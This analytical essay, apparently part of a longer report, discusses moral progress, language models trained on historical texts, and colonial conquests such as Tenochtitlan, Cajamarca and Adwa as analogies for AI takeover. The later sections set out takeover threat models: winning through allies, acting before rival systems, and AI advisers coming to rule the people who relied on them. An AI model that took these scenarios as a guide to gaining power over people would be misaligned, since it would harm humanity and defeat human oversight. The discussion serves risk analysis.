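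But influential people can spread mistakes too. In the early twentieth century many scientists and social reformers supported eugenics, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws these reformers promoted. Huemer could fairly reply that most people later recognised this as a mistake, but that means a reform's success does not show it was right until long afterwards.

Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the same history makes more sense if there are no moral truths independent of human minds. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because people can learn that they were wrong by their own standards whether or not any standard is true for everyone.

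Huemer's argument also assumes that liberal values are plausibly true, which someone from 1300 might deny. Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this problem by judging how a change came about instead of its result. Doctors trust a drug trial more if neither they nor their patients know who received the drug, because this prevents wishful thinking. Anderson thinks moral beliefs likewise deserve more trust if people reached them in ways that correct for bias, especially the bias of those in power.

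Her main example is American slavery. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. Anyone could see from this that the claims were false without first agreeing on a moral theory.

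Even opponents of slavery needed correcting. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but proposed freeing slaves over several decades so that their owners would not be ruined. Anderson infers that Condorcet was biased, since he agreed that slavery violated the slaves' rights and had not asked women to wait for theirs.

Anderson concludes that careful thought is often not enough, and that people with less power have to make their objections hard to ignore. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, calls this "contention" and includes lawsuits, protests and revolutions as well as arguments. The learning continued after emancipation. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried different systems of free labour, and how freed people's disputes over the terms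 changed what others understood by freedom.

The life of John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", supports her. He was deeply religious, but he captained a slave ship and saw nothing wrong with it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. When he published his attack on the trade in 1788, he had known the facts at first hand for more than thirty years.

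Contention has limits as a way of learning. Animals and future generations cannot organise a protest, but many countries have laws to protect them, so people must have learned in another way. Protest can also serve a bad cause. White Southerners organised on a large scale against school desegregation in the 1950s, and they were wrong despite their sincerity. Anderson can answer that they were defending their own power, but that answer requires knowing who holds power over whom, which people in a dispute often disagree about.

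### Foragers, farmers and factory workers

In 1982, on his first excavation in Greece, Ian Morris saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When somebody asked the man why his wife wasn't riding, he answered that she didn't have a donkey.

Morris tells this story in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He thinks the old man's values were normal for a farmer and that the students who found them shocking had the values of people who live on coal and oil. In his view, how a society gets its energy determines which kinds of organisation work best, and societies whose values suit that organisation tend to outcompete the others. The table summarises his generalisations.

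| Typical attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Partly acceptable |
| Inequality between men and women | Partly acceptable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Partly acceptable | Less acceptable | Bad |

Foragers own little and move often, so it is hard for one of them to dominate the rest. A farming state needs somebody to organise irrigation, defence and taxes, and most people to obey. An industrial economy works better when workers are educated and can change jobs, and when customers can afford what the factories make, and inherited rank hinders both.

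Morris recognises that there are exceptions. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America kept slaves, and the farmers of ancient Athens had a democracy, though only for male citizens. But if the general pattern is right, it is a problem for Huemer, who thinks early societies began with the worst moral mistakes and then improved, because foragers were closer to us on political rank than the farmers who came between. Huemer's account fits violence better. He cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in early societies were killings.

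The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart found a similar effect within a single lifetime. In 1970 he and his colleagues asked people in six Western European countries which two of four goals mattered most to them: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, or protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". Overall, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one. Among people over 65 the ratio was more than ten to one, while among those born after the Second World War the two groups were about equal.

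Surveys over the next thirty-five years found that each generation mostly kept its priorities as it aged, apart from temporary shifts when inflation was high. This was evidence against the explanation that young people were more idealistic and would become materialists as they got older. By the early 2000s postmaterialists were about as common as materialists in these countries, largely because older generations had died. Inglehart concluded that people who grow up with enough food and safety take them for granted and care more about freedom.

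Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. Inglehart could answer that aristocrats were secure only as long as they kept other people down, so they had a reason to fear equality that a Swedish schoolteacher doesn't have.

Inglehart also found that a country's history still affects its people's values. People in historically Protestant countries gave different answers from people in formerly communist ones, even when the countries were about equally rich. Prosperity may therefore shift values in a similar direction everywhere without making them the same.

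Huemer thinks it would take a remarkable coincidence for economic causes to end slavery, give women the vote and make war less glorious at about the same time. Morris and Inglehart attribute all three changes to the growth of an industrial economy, so their explanation doesn't require a coincidence. It is also compatible with learning, because someone who no longer profits from a custom may find it easier to see what is wrong with it.

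### The abolition of slavery

The philosopher William MacAskill gives accidents a larger role. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that a world with our technology might still have legal slavery if history had gone differently. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how quickly opinion moved in Britain. Within a few years of the abolition campaign's start in the 1780s, people across the country sent petitions to Parliament and many stopped buying sugar grown by slaves, which nobody at the time could have predicted.

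MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* why the British abolition movement did not begin until the late 1780s. Brown attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the conflict, British writers mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while they owned slaves, and Americans blamed Britain for the slave trade. After Britain lost the war, its people could restore the country's reputation by opposing the trade. The loss of the southern colonies also left Parliament with fewer slaveholders to satisfy.

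If learning ended slavery, new arguments or testimony should have come before the change, and people should have given up slavery even when doing so left them somewhat worse off. If material conditions ended it, slavery should have disappeared where it stopped being profitable or where people who did not profit from it gained power. If it ended mostly by accident, the timing should have depended on events that had little to do with whether slavery was justified, and the change should have been easy to reverse.

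The arguments against slavery and serfdom were old. In 1257 Bologna bought the freedom of nearly 6,000 serfs and listed their names in a book, the *Liber Paradisus*, which opens with the statement that God created people free. The city also had a financial motive, because free citizens paid it taxes and serfs did not. The physician of 1300 would have grown up among the freed serfs' children and grandchildren. But about a century after the serfs were freed, Florence, short of workers after the Black Death, allowed its citizens to import non-Christian slaves. Later critics did not prevent the Atlantic slave trade either, though the French thinker Jean Bodin called for abolition as early as the 1570s, according to the Open University.

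So arguments alone do not explain when slavery ended. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has suggested that people gave it up when they began to find it dishonourable. The New York Review of Books reports that he gives the same explanation for the end of duelling in Britain and of footbinding in China. If he is right, people may have heard good reasons to stop for centuries and acted on them only when their reputations were at stake.

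Falling profits do not explain the date well either. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its West Indian colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still growing and the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Industry made slavery more profitable in some places. As textile mills bought more cotton, the number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it promised the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and nothing to the people it freed.

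Industry may have mattered more through politics. It created manufacturers and workers who could organise. They owned no plantations and resented the landowners who dominated Parliament. In the winter of 1787–88 more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade, although the town's economy depended on cotton, much of it grown by slaves. By the 1830s about a fifth of British people over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition.

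But the campaign against slavery could have failed. It stopped making progress in the 1790s because of a conservative reaction to the French Revolution, and it recovered partly because slaves rebelled. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after the uprising that led to Haiti's independence, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. France did not abolish it for good until 1848. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown thinks this history suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable.

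Huemer's best evidence that values did not change by accident is that every country eventually abolished slavery, but these countries did not decide independently. The British navy suppressed the slave trade for decades, and in 1850 its ships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, after which Brazil enforced its own ban on the trade. A powerful country can spread its values around the world even if it came to them by accident. Forced labour can also return in an industrial economy, as it did in Germany, where more than seven million foreigners were working in 1944, most of them against their will.

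This evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, because each is loose enough to fit it. Huemer allows that moral learning can take centuries. Someone who prefers a material explanation can point to political power instead of profits, and someone who thinks the change was an accident can accept almost any date for it. The explanations can also all be true. Industry gave more people the means to oppose slavery, the testimony of slaves and sailors gave them reasons to oppose it, and the American war helped determine when they did so.

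At least some of the change was learning. Slaveholders had claimed that slaves were content, and people could see that this was false. But it took a war, a mass campaign and several revolts for a society to act on what Bodin had understood two centuries earlier, so abolition is only modest evidence that modern societies are wise.

### Farming without a change of heart

People may also lack control of the future, whatever their values. Ben Garfinkel argued in an online discussion that a change in values did not drive the Neolithic transition, in which people took up farming. Inequality, slavery and disease became more common in farming societies, but not because people had first come to favour hierarchy and slavery or become more willing to risk disease. Those changes in values mostly followed the change in technology and the economy.

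Suppose one of two neighbouring bands takes up farming and the other refuses because its members value their freedom. The farmers may eat worse and fall ill more often, but their land feeds many more people. After some generations the farmers outnumber the foragers and take their land. Hardly anybody is left who holds the foragers' values, even though the foragers never gave them up.

Garfinkel guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. Someone replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two regions have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can matter a great deal and last for more than a thousand years, as the religious difference between Europe and the Middle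 East has. He still thinks that technology explains more over longer periods.

Garfinkel thinks AI could likewise produce a future that people would find alien and bad, even if it turned out to be fairly easy to make each AI system do what its designers intend. Companies and governments might adopt the systems because their rivals had, much as the foragers' neighbours took up farming. Hanson's fear that our descendants will have strange values would then be only part of the problem, since people could end up with a future they think is bad even if their values stayed the same.

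Present-day humanity has one advantage over the foragers in that its members can sometimes agree to give up a profitable technology. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased most of them out. No group of foragers could have made such an agreement with every band on the continent. This is a gain in collective wisdom, although governments have found it much harder to agree on limits that cost more, such as those on carbon dioxide.

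### Fifteen confident judgements

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that we are probably committing a terrible wrong without knowing it, one on the scale of slavery, for which many members of society share the responsibility. If he is right, we can't conclude that we are wiser than people in the past just by counting their crimes.

He begins by observing that nearly every society has done something dreadful that most of its members thought acceptable. The Romans were proud that they, unlike the "barbarians", had abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Their pride was partly justified, but they could not see how much progress remained. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

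His other argument is about probability. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen independent judgements, for example that our prisons, our treatment of the world's poor and our laws on abortion are not catastrophically wrong. The chance that all fifteen are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

We are therefore slightly more likely than not to be badly wrong about at least one of them. Williams considers this conservative, because a full list would be longer and many of the judgements deserve less than 95 per cent confidence. Some of the possible mistakes are also opposites, such as fighting too many foreign wars and fighting too few, so a country cannot avoid the risk by always doing less.

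The figure assumes that the judgements are independent, and they may not be. If all fifteen came from one way of thinking that had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about everything and was otherwise reliable, there would be a 95 per cent chance that all fifteen were correct. Our moral judgements probably share some sources, so the calculation may exaggerate the risk of error in such a short list. Williams's argument from history does not depend on this assumption of independence.

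The argument that we may be badly wrong, as earlier societies were, relies on our own values to judge those societies. That seems to be a weakness, but doubting our values does not avoid the conclusion. If we are right about the past, nearly every earlier society was badly wrong while feeling confident, so our own confidence is poor evidence that we are different. If we are wrong about the past, we are already making a serious moral mistake.

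This limits how much we can learn by judging the past from here. We can be confident that abolishing slavery was an improvement, because the actions of enslaved people support that judgement and the defence of slavery relied on false claims. Judging a civilisation's conduct as a whole is much harder. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, vastly more than in 1300. If the suffering of these animals matters nearly as much as some philosophers think, the present could be worse overall than the Middle Ages, and our descendants might doubt that we were the wiser society.

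Williams recommends faster progress in ethics and science, since people may need to know whether dolphins are conscious before they can know whether it is wrong to kill them. He also wants societies to keep enough money and flexibility to change course. In 1861 Congress, hoping to avoid a civil war, passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have prevented the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it. In Williams's view, even people who supported slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. By this standard, a society is wise if it can find and correct its mistakes, which is easier to check than whether its values are right.

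### Models trained on old books

Nobody can ask people of earlier centuries what would have changed their minds, so some researchers have tried to build language models to simulate their answers. *ProgressGym* (2024) took two sizes of Llama, a modern model from Meta, and trained them further on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. An analysis of the texts found that religion was most prominent in the sixteenth century, the time of the Reformation, and declined sharply after the seventeenth.

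But Llama had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing, so its thirteenth-century version may still contain information about what came later. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warns that such models may bring present-day assumptions into the past. A safer but more expensive method is to train a model only on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and tested the model on 2,344 historical events to check that it had no information about later ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model of classical Chinese, which is meant to contain no information from after 1840.

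The best test so far, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), covers English from 1831 to 1930 with 866 questions based on 187 texts. Models have to answer as a particular kind of writer would have. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was in bringing Western education to India. A British colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay, but in 1922 an Indian nationalist historian credited Indians, who had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. Because the two sources disagree, a model that gives only "the view of the time" hasn't answered the question.

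When models had to write a passage that suited its time and author, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7 out of 100, with GPT-6 Astra just behind. Genuine passages averaged 90. Talkie-1930, a much smaller model trained only on old texts, scored 32.9. It did better than the modern models when Underwood and colleagues instead measured the probability each model assigned to the genuine answers, but it still ranked the right answer first in only 25 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question. They conclude that no model is yet reliable enough for the historical research they have in mind.

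GPT-6 can usually match the style of a given year to within about four years, but it tends to exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms. For example, it may make women in nineteenth-century stories too pious. Anyone who used a modern model like this to measure how far values have changed would probably overestimate the change.

Better models could still be useful. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring the probability a model assigns to each piece of advice at different dates, in different countries and in different kinds of writing. Historians could do the same with sentences from antislavery pamphlets, to see whether the arguments became more acceptable before the campaign of the 1780s or only during it. The results would help show whether the campaigners changed opinion or expressed an opinion that was already spreading.

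A model trained on a past era's texts would not show what most people thought, because most people published nothing. Very few slaves left any writing, and few peasants did in 1300. The model also could not be used to carry out the test that Carlsmith proposed for the Greeks, of asking what they would approve of on reflection. Suppose a model trained on texts up to 1788 is given the autobiography that Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published in 1789. It might accurately predict a Jamaican planter's written reply. But the planter had a fortune to defend, and his reply could be very different from what he would have come to believe if he had thought it through honestly.

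## What happened when societies of unequal capability met

Encounters between societies of the same period are better evidence of how a large advantage affects the weaker side. Comparing 1300 with today cannot show this, because the people of the two periods never met.

### Tenochtitlan and Cajamarca

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés reached the city with help from peoples who resented Aztec rule. He then took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him for some months.

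In 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez arrived to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. Meanwhile the soldiers he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled by night with heavy losses. Smallpox then spread through Mexico and killed the next emperor, along with many people on both sides.

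When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, according to Kokotajlo (2020), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, but thirteen Spanish-built boats helped cut the island city off from food and water, and it fell in August.

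Francisco Pizarro asked Cortés for advice before invading Peru and used a similar plan. On 16 November 1532 he was waiting in the town of Cajamarca with four cannon, a dozen slow, heavy guns and 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, left his army outside and entered the square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, killed at least 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa without losing a soldier.

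Pizarro had arrived at a good moment. An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had won only that April. Atahualpa's commanders obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner and held back their troops for fear of getting him killed. Pizarro executed him the following July and took the capital, Cusco, in November with the help of thousands of Andean allies.

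The rest of the conquest was much slower. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cusco for ten months. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, drew on these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years after 1506, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

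Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and strategy, and little knowledge of the region. It can do so even while fighting among itself, as the Spaniards did. He doubts that luck or rare talent explains why three such conquerors came from one corner of Europe within thirty years.

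Kokotajlo also doubts that technology alone explains the conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He attributes the difference to the invaders' strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had learned by experience. The Spaniards had already conquered Caribbean islands, and the Portuguese had spent decades taking ports and building forts along the African coast. The Incas, by contrast, knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

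However, the thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of skill. Five hundred warriors from Tlaxcala would already have had enemies all over Mexico, while a newcomer could offer an alliance to anyone.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so each victory brings allies for the next battle. Cortés, for example, never had to defeat millions of people with only 500 men. An initial advantage therefore only has to be large enough to win the early fights.

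### Allies and epidemics

Kokotajlo had relied on Wikipedia, so he wrote down some predictions and checked them against a long nineteenth-century history. He reported the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, ranking horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the boats might belong higher, since Cortés may have needed them to win. The Aztecs learned to deal with cavalry and cannon fairly quickly, but only by losing battles.

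A commenter there objected to the choice of book and recommended the historians Matthew Restall and John Thornton and the political scientist J. C. Sharman. As the commenter reads them, Cortés and Pizarro relied on local allies to bring down fairly new and very unpopular empires, and for a long time they controlled far less than the word "conquest" suggests. The Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In India the Portuguese took some disputed coastal territory and became one minor power among many.

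The written evidence may also exaggerate the conquerors' skill, since much of it comes from them. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner warns that Spanish sources present the invasion as a just war and make the local people seem childlike. Some Spaniards disputed that picture. In *Conquest*, Winter describes the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas's 1542 account of massacres under Cortés and Pizarro.

For the Tlaxcalans, the siege of 1521 was partly a war of their own, in which some foreigners helped them defeat an old enemy. Spain afterwards treated them better than other peoples, but it broke its treaties with them and ended up ruling them too. Kokotajlo replies to the sceptics that what matters is the last moment when the local people could still have driven the invaders out, however long full control took. In the summer of 1520 the defeated Spaniards were sheltering in Tlaxcala, and the Tlaxcalans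 could probably have destroyed them, but a few years later it was too late to drive the Spanish out.

Matthew Barnett, another critic, thought disease was the main cause. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had some immunity to the diseases that killed Native Americans, while malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine to treat it.

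Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that if a force beats an enemy that began ten thousand times its size, it has still won against odds of a thousand to one, even if disease had first killed 90 per cent of the enemy's people. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90 per cent of its people is less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command has collapsed and it may hardly be a society at all.

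Population losses of 90 per cent built up over roughly a century of repeated epidemics, and most people in central Mexico were probably still alive in 1521. Smallpox weakened the defence of Tenochtitlan, but it had not yet arrived when Cortés captured Moctezuma. Disease may explain why Spanish rule lasted better than it explains the conquest, because each new generation had fewer people who could rebel. Kokotajlo found no clear evidence of this in his reading, though he admits he may have missed some.

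His three cases also leave out the failures. In 1528 the same Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had fought at Cajamarca, landed there in 1539 with more than 600 men. He searched for three years without finding an empire to seize and died by the Mississippi. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor either, killed the Spanish governor in 1553. They adopted horses and kept most of their land until the 1880s. Even Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea.

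Small advantages were enough against a centralised empire with many enemies, where one hostage could paralyse an army and thousands of people were waiting for an ally, but they were often not enough elsewhere.

### Omdurman

By the end of the nineteenth century, the difference in weapons could be large enough to decide a battle almost by itself. On 2 September 1898, about 50,000 Sudanese attacked an army of about 26,000 under the British general Herbert Kitchener near Omdurman, on the Nile. The Sudanese fought for the Mahdist state, which a religious movement had founded after driving out Sudan's Egyptian rulers in the 1880s. About 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men.

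The Mahdists attacked in daylight across open ground, towards artillery, rapid-firing rifles, Maxim machine guns and gunboats on the river. Few got close enough to use a spear. Their ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had considered attacking at night, when long-range fire would have been much less accurate, but decided to wait for morning.

A better decision by the Khalifa might have saved many lives, but it probably would not have saved his state. Kitchener had built a railway across the desert to supply his army and could have brought more men if he had lost.

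Fifteen years earlier the Mahdists had done much better. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British commander, and in 1885 they took Khartoum. They captured thousands of rifles and several steamers, and they set up an arsenal to make ammunition. But their enemies meanwhile acquired the Maxim gun and built the railway, so the gap in capability widened even though the Mahdists were learning.

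Local soldiers mattered here too. About two thirds of Kitchener's army were Egyptian or Sudanese, and some of the Sudanese had once fought for the Mahdists.

### Adwa and Japan

Two years before Omdurman, an African army had defeated a European one. In 1889 Italy signed a treaty with Menelik II, soon to be emperor of Ethiopia. The Italian version made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, while the Amharic version let Menelik use Italian diplomats if he wished. He rejected the Italian reading and prepared for war.

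Menelik had been buying rifles for years. Some came from French dealers, and some from Italy itself, which had wanted his support against the previous emperor. By 1896 he could bring modern artillery and about 100,000 men to Adwa, most of them with firearms. The Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, had about 17,000 men, including several thousand Eritreans.

Baratieri advanced on the night of 29 February in separate columns, with a poor map. The columns lost touch in the mountains, and in the morning the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. About 6,000 of Baratieri's men and probably between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died.

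Several of Menelik's commanders were regional princes who had been his rivals, and Italy had hoped some of them would change sides, but they fought for him. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia as independent, though it kept Eritrea. By 1935 the gap in military capability had widened again. Italy invaded that year with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and it occupied the country until 1941.

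Japan went further and closed the gap. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had nothing that could match them. Its government knew how dangerous resistance could be, because Dutch traders at Nagasaki had told it how Britain defeated China a decade earlier. Within five years it had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from the jurisdiction of its courts.

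Many samurai were furious, and two of the strongest domains fired on foreign ships. After British, French, Dutch and American warships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864, both domains started buying Western arms. They overthrew the shogun's government in 1868. France had trained some of the shogun's troops and British merchants had armed his opponents, but neither side invited a foreign army to fight for it.

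Japan's new government sent half its leaders abroad for almost two years to study Western institutions, hired thousands of foreign experts, and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling. British shipyards built Japan's battleships, but Japanese officers commanded them when the navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. Nearly 5,000 Russians and 117 Japanese died.

It had taken 52 years. Japan also used its new strength as Europeans had used theirs, taking Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910.

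### What decided the outcomes

| Encounter | Time the less advanced side had to study the other | Its unity | What the more advanced side wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1519–21 | About two years | Subjects and neighbours joined the invaders | Gold, tribute and labour | Conquest |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | A few years at most | Just out of a civil war | Gold, tribute and labour | Conquest, over forty years |
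| Adwa, 1896 | Decades | Rival princes fought together | A protectorate and land for settlers | Independence until 1936 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | Decades | A loyal army, but Sudanese fought on both sides | Control of the Nile | Conquest |
| Japan, 1853–1905 | About fifty years | A short civil war without foreign armies | Trade and ports | Independence |

The size of the gap alone does not explain these results. The Spaniards' advantage over the Aztecs was in some ways smaller than the Americans' over Japan, since nobody could have stopped Perry from shelling the capital.

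Time to prepare helped only societies that could use it. The Khalifa had as long as Menelik, but his enemies held Sudan's main port and controlled the Nile downstream, so he could buy few modern weapons. Menelik could trade with several European countries that distrusted each other. Rivalry among stronger powers therefore helps a weaker society if it can trade with more than one of them. The Aztecs had no such chance, and when Cortés defeated Narváez, he gained a larger army.

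Rivalry between conquerors is relevant to the hope that several AI systems would keep each other in check. *Cortés, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* considers AI systems that expect to fall behind newer ones and so could have a reason to act early. Cortés was in a similar position. If he had waited, Narváez or someone else would have taken his place.

The stronger side's aims also mattered. Spain needed people to work in its mines and pay tribute, so it had a reason to keep its new subjects alive, though it often treated them so badly that they died anyway. Settlers who wanted land had no such reason. Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee land, and the Cherokee lost it even though they had learned a great deal from their neighbours. By the 1830s they had a written language, a constitution, a newspaper and prosperous farms. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had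 no authority over their territory, but President Jackson did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for the west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

Horses show what can happen to a population when its labour is no longer needed. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. The remaining horses survive because people like them. If an AI system could do all human work and wanted the land and energy people use, it would be more like the settlers in Georgia than like Pizarro. These cases do not show whether it would want that land and energy.

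### The Aztecs as a warning about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use such encounters to explain why nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would win. In a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, they guess that it would use strange technology that people didn't know was possible. They say this would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns", and that it is what usually happens when groups with different levels of technology meet.

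The example is weaker than it sounds. Guns were new to the Aztecs, but Kokotajlo ranks them below horses and steel in importance, and Cortés could not have taken the city without his allies. Guns did decide the battle at Omdurman, but the Mahdists knew what guns could do and had thousands of their own. In these cases the strangest weapons were not the decisive ones. This is hardly reassuring, because it means people can also lose to weapons they understand.

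The kidnapping of Atahualpa is a better example of surprise. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk suggested that the Spaniards were slightly "uncontainable" to the Incas, in Yudkowsky's sense, because they did something the Incas had not imagined. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well enough but lacked experience of first meetings with foreigners, which the Spaniards had gained on one island after another. An AI system might not have this experience at first, though it could read about every conquest on record.

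Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. A real conquest is better evidence than a parable, but the lesson still depends on which conquest one chooses. A reader who starts from Adwa will be more hopeful than one who starts from Tenochtitlan.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a more intelligent opponent, but Cortés was presumably no cleverer than Moctezuma, and Kitchener's soldiers were no cleverer than the Khalifa's. These cases all show what better weapons, organisation, experience and luck can do for people with the same kind of brain. They aren't direct evidence of what greater intelligence can do, so they can't show that a superintelligence would win.

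But the same fact also makes the cases more worrying, because if differences in equipment and experience were enough to destroy empires, an AI system might not need to be vastly cleverer than people to defeat them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people and had more resources, two advantages that the conquistadors won without.

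Weaker societies could also recover, because their people had brains equal to those of the stronger side and could learn anything it could do. The Mapuche learned to ride, and the Japanese learned to command battleships. People facing a superintelligence might be unable to learn its methods, or might need decades to learn them and have only months.

AI systems would have a weakness of their own at first, because they would depend on people to run power stations, make chips and carry out instructions. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the winners then find that their advisers rule them. The humans allied with the AI systems would be in the best position to prevent this, as the Tlaxcalan allies of the Spanish were in 1520, but they would have to recognise the danger while the AI systems were still helping them to win.

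## Whether human members keep large collectives safe for humans

People have lived with states for about five thousand years and with large companies for about four hundred, and some take this as a reason to worry less about AI. Organisations already outperform individuals at many tasks, and their goals differ from those of the people around them, since a company pursues profit and a state may pursue territory. Yet they have not wiped people out, and most people would rather live with them than without them. A system can therefore be more capable than people and have different goals without being fatal to them.

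Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses this record to test the usual argument for fearing AI, which she summarises in three claims:

1. A superhuman AI system would probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals would probably be so bad that achieving them would leave the future about as worthless to humans as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly gathering money and power.

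Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies pursue goals because their owners profit when they do. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that covers everything people care about, and a company that sought only revenue might do well for years before it harmed everyone. A large company can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument therefore predicts that corporations will destroy humanity or take over the world. Few people believe this, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

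One possible answer Grace considers is that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. Another is that corporations may not be clever or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Either might be right, but the argument about AI would then have to show that AI lacks the same protection. She thinks AI risk is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

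### Whether a company could outgrow humanity

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even Walmart employs only about 2.1 million people, or about one in 4,000 worldwide. A company's employees also agree only partly on what they want, and coordinating them takes a lot of work.

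Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to keep improving because people will keep setting them harder tasks. For example, if one political party uses AI to place its advertisements, the other will want a better system. Eventually, they argue, people will set tasks harder than overpowering humanity, and will build systems that can do them.

This gives Grace the difference she asked for. It also makes the history of corporations much less useful as evidence, because corporations have stayed small compared with humanity, and their history can't show what would happen if something outgrew that limit.

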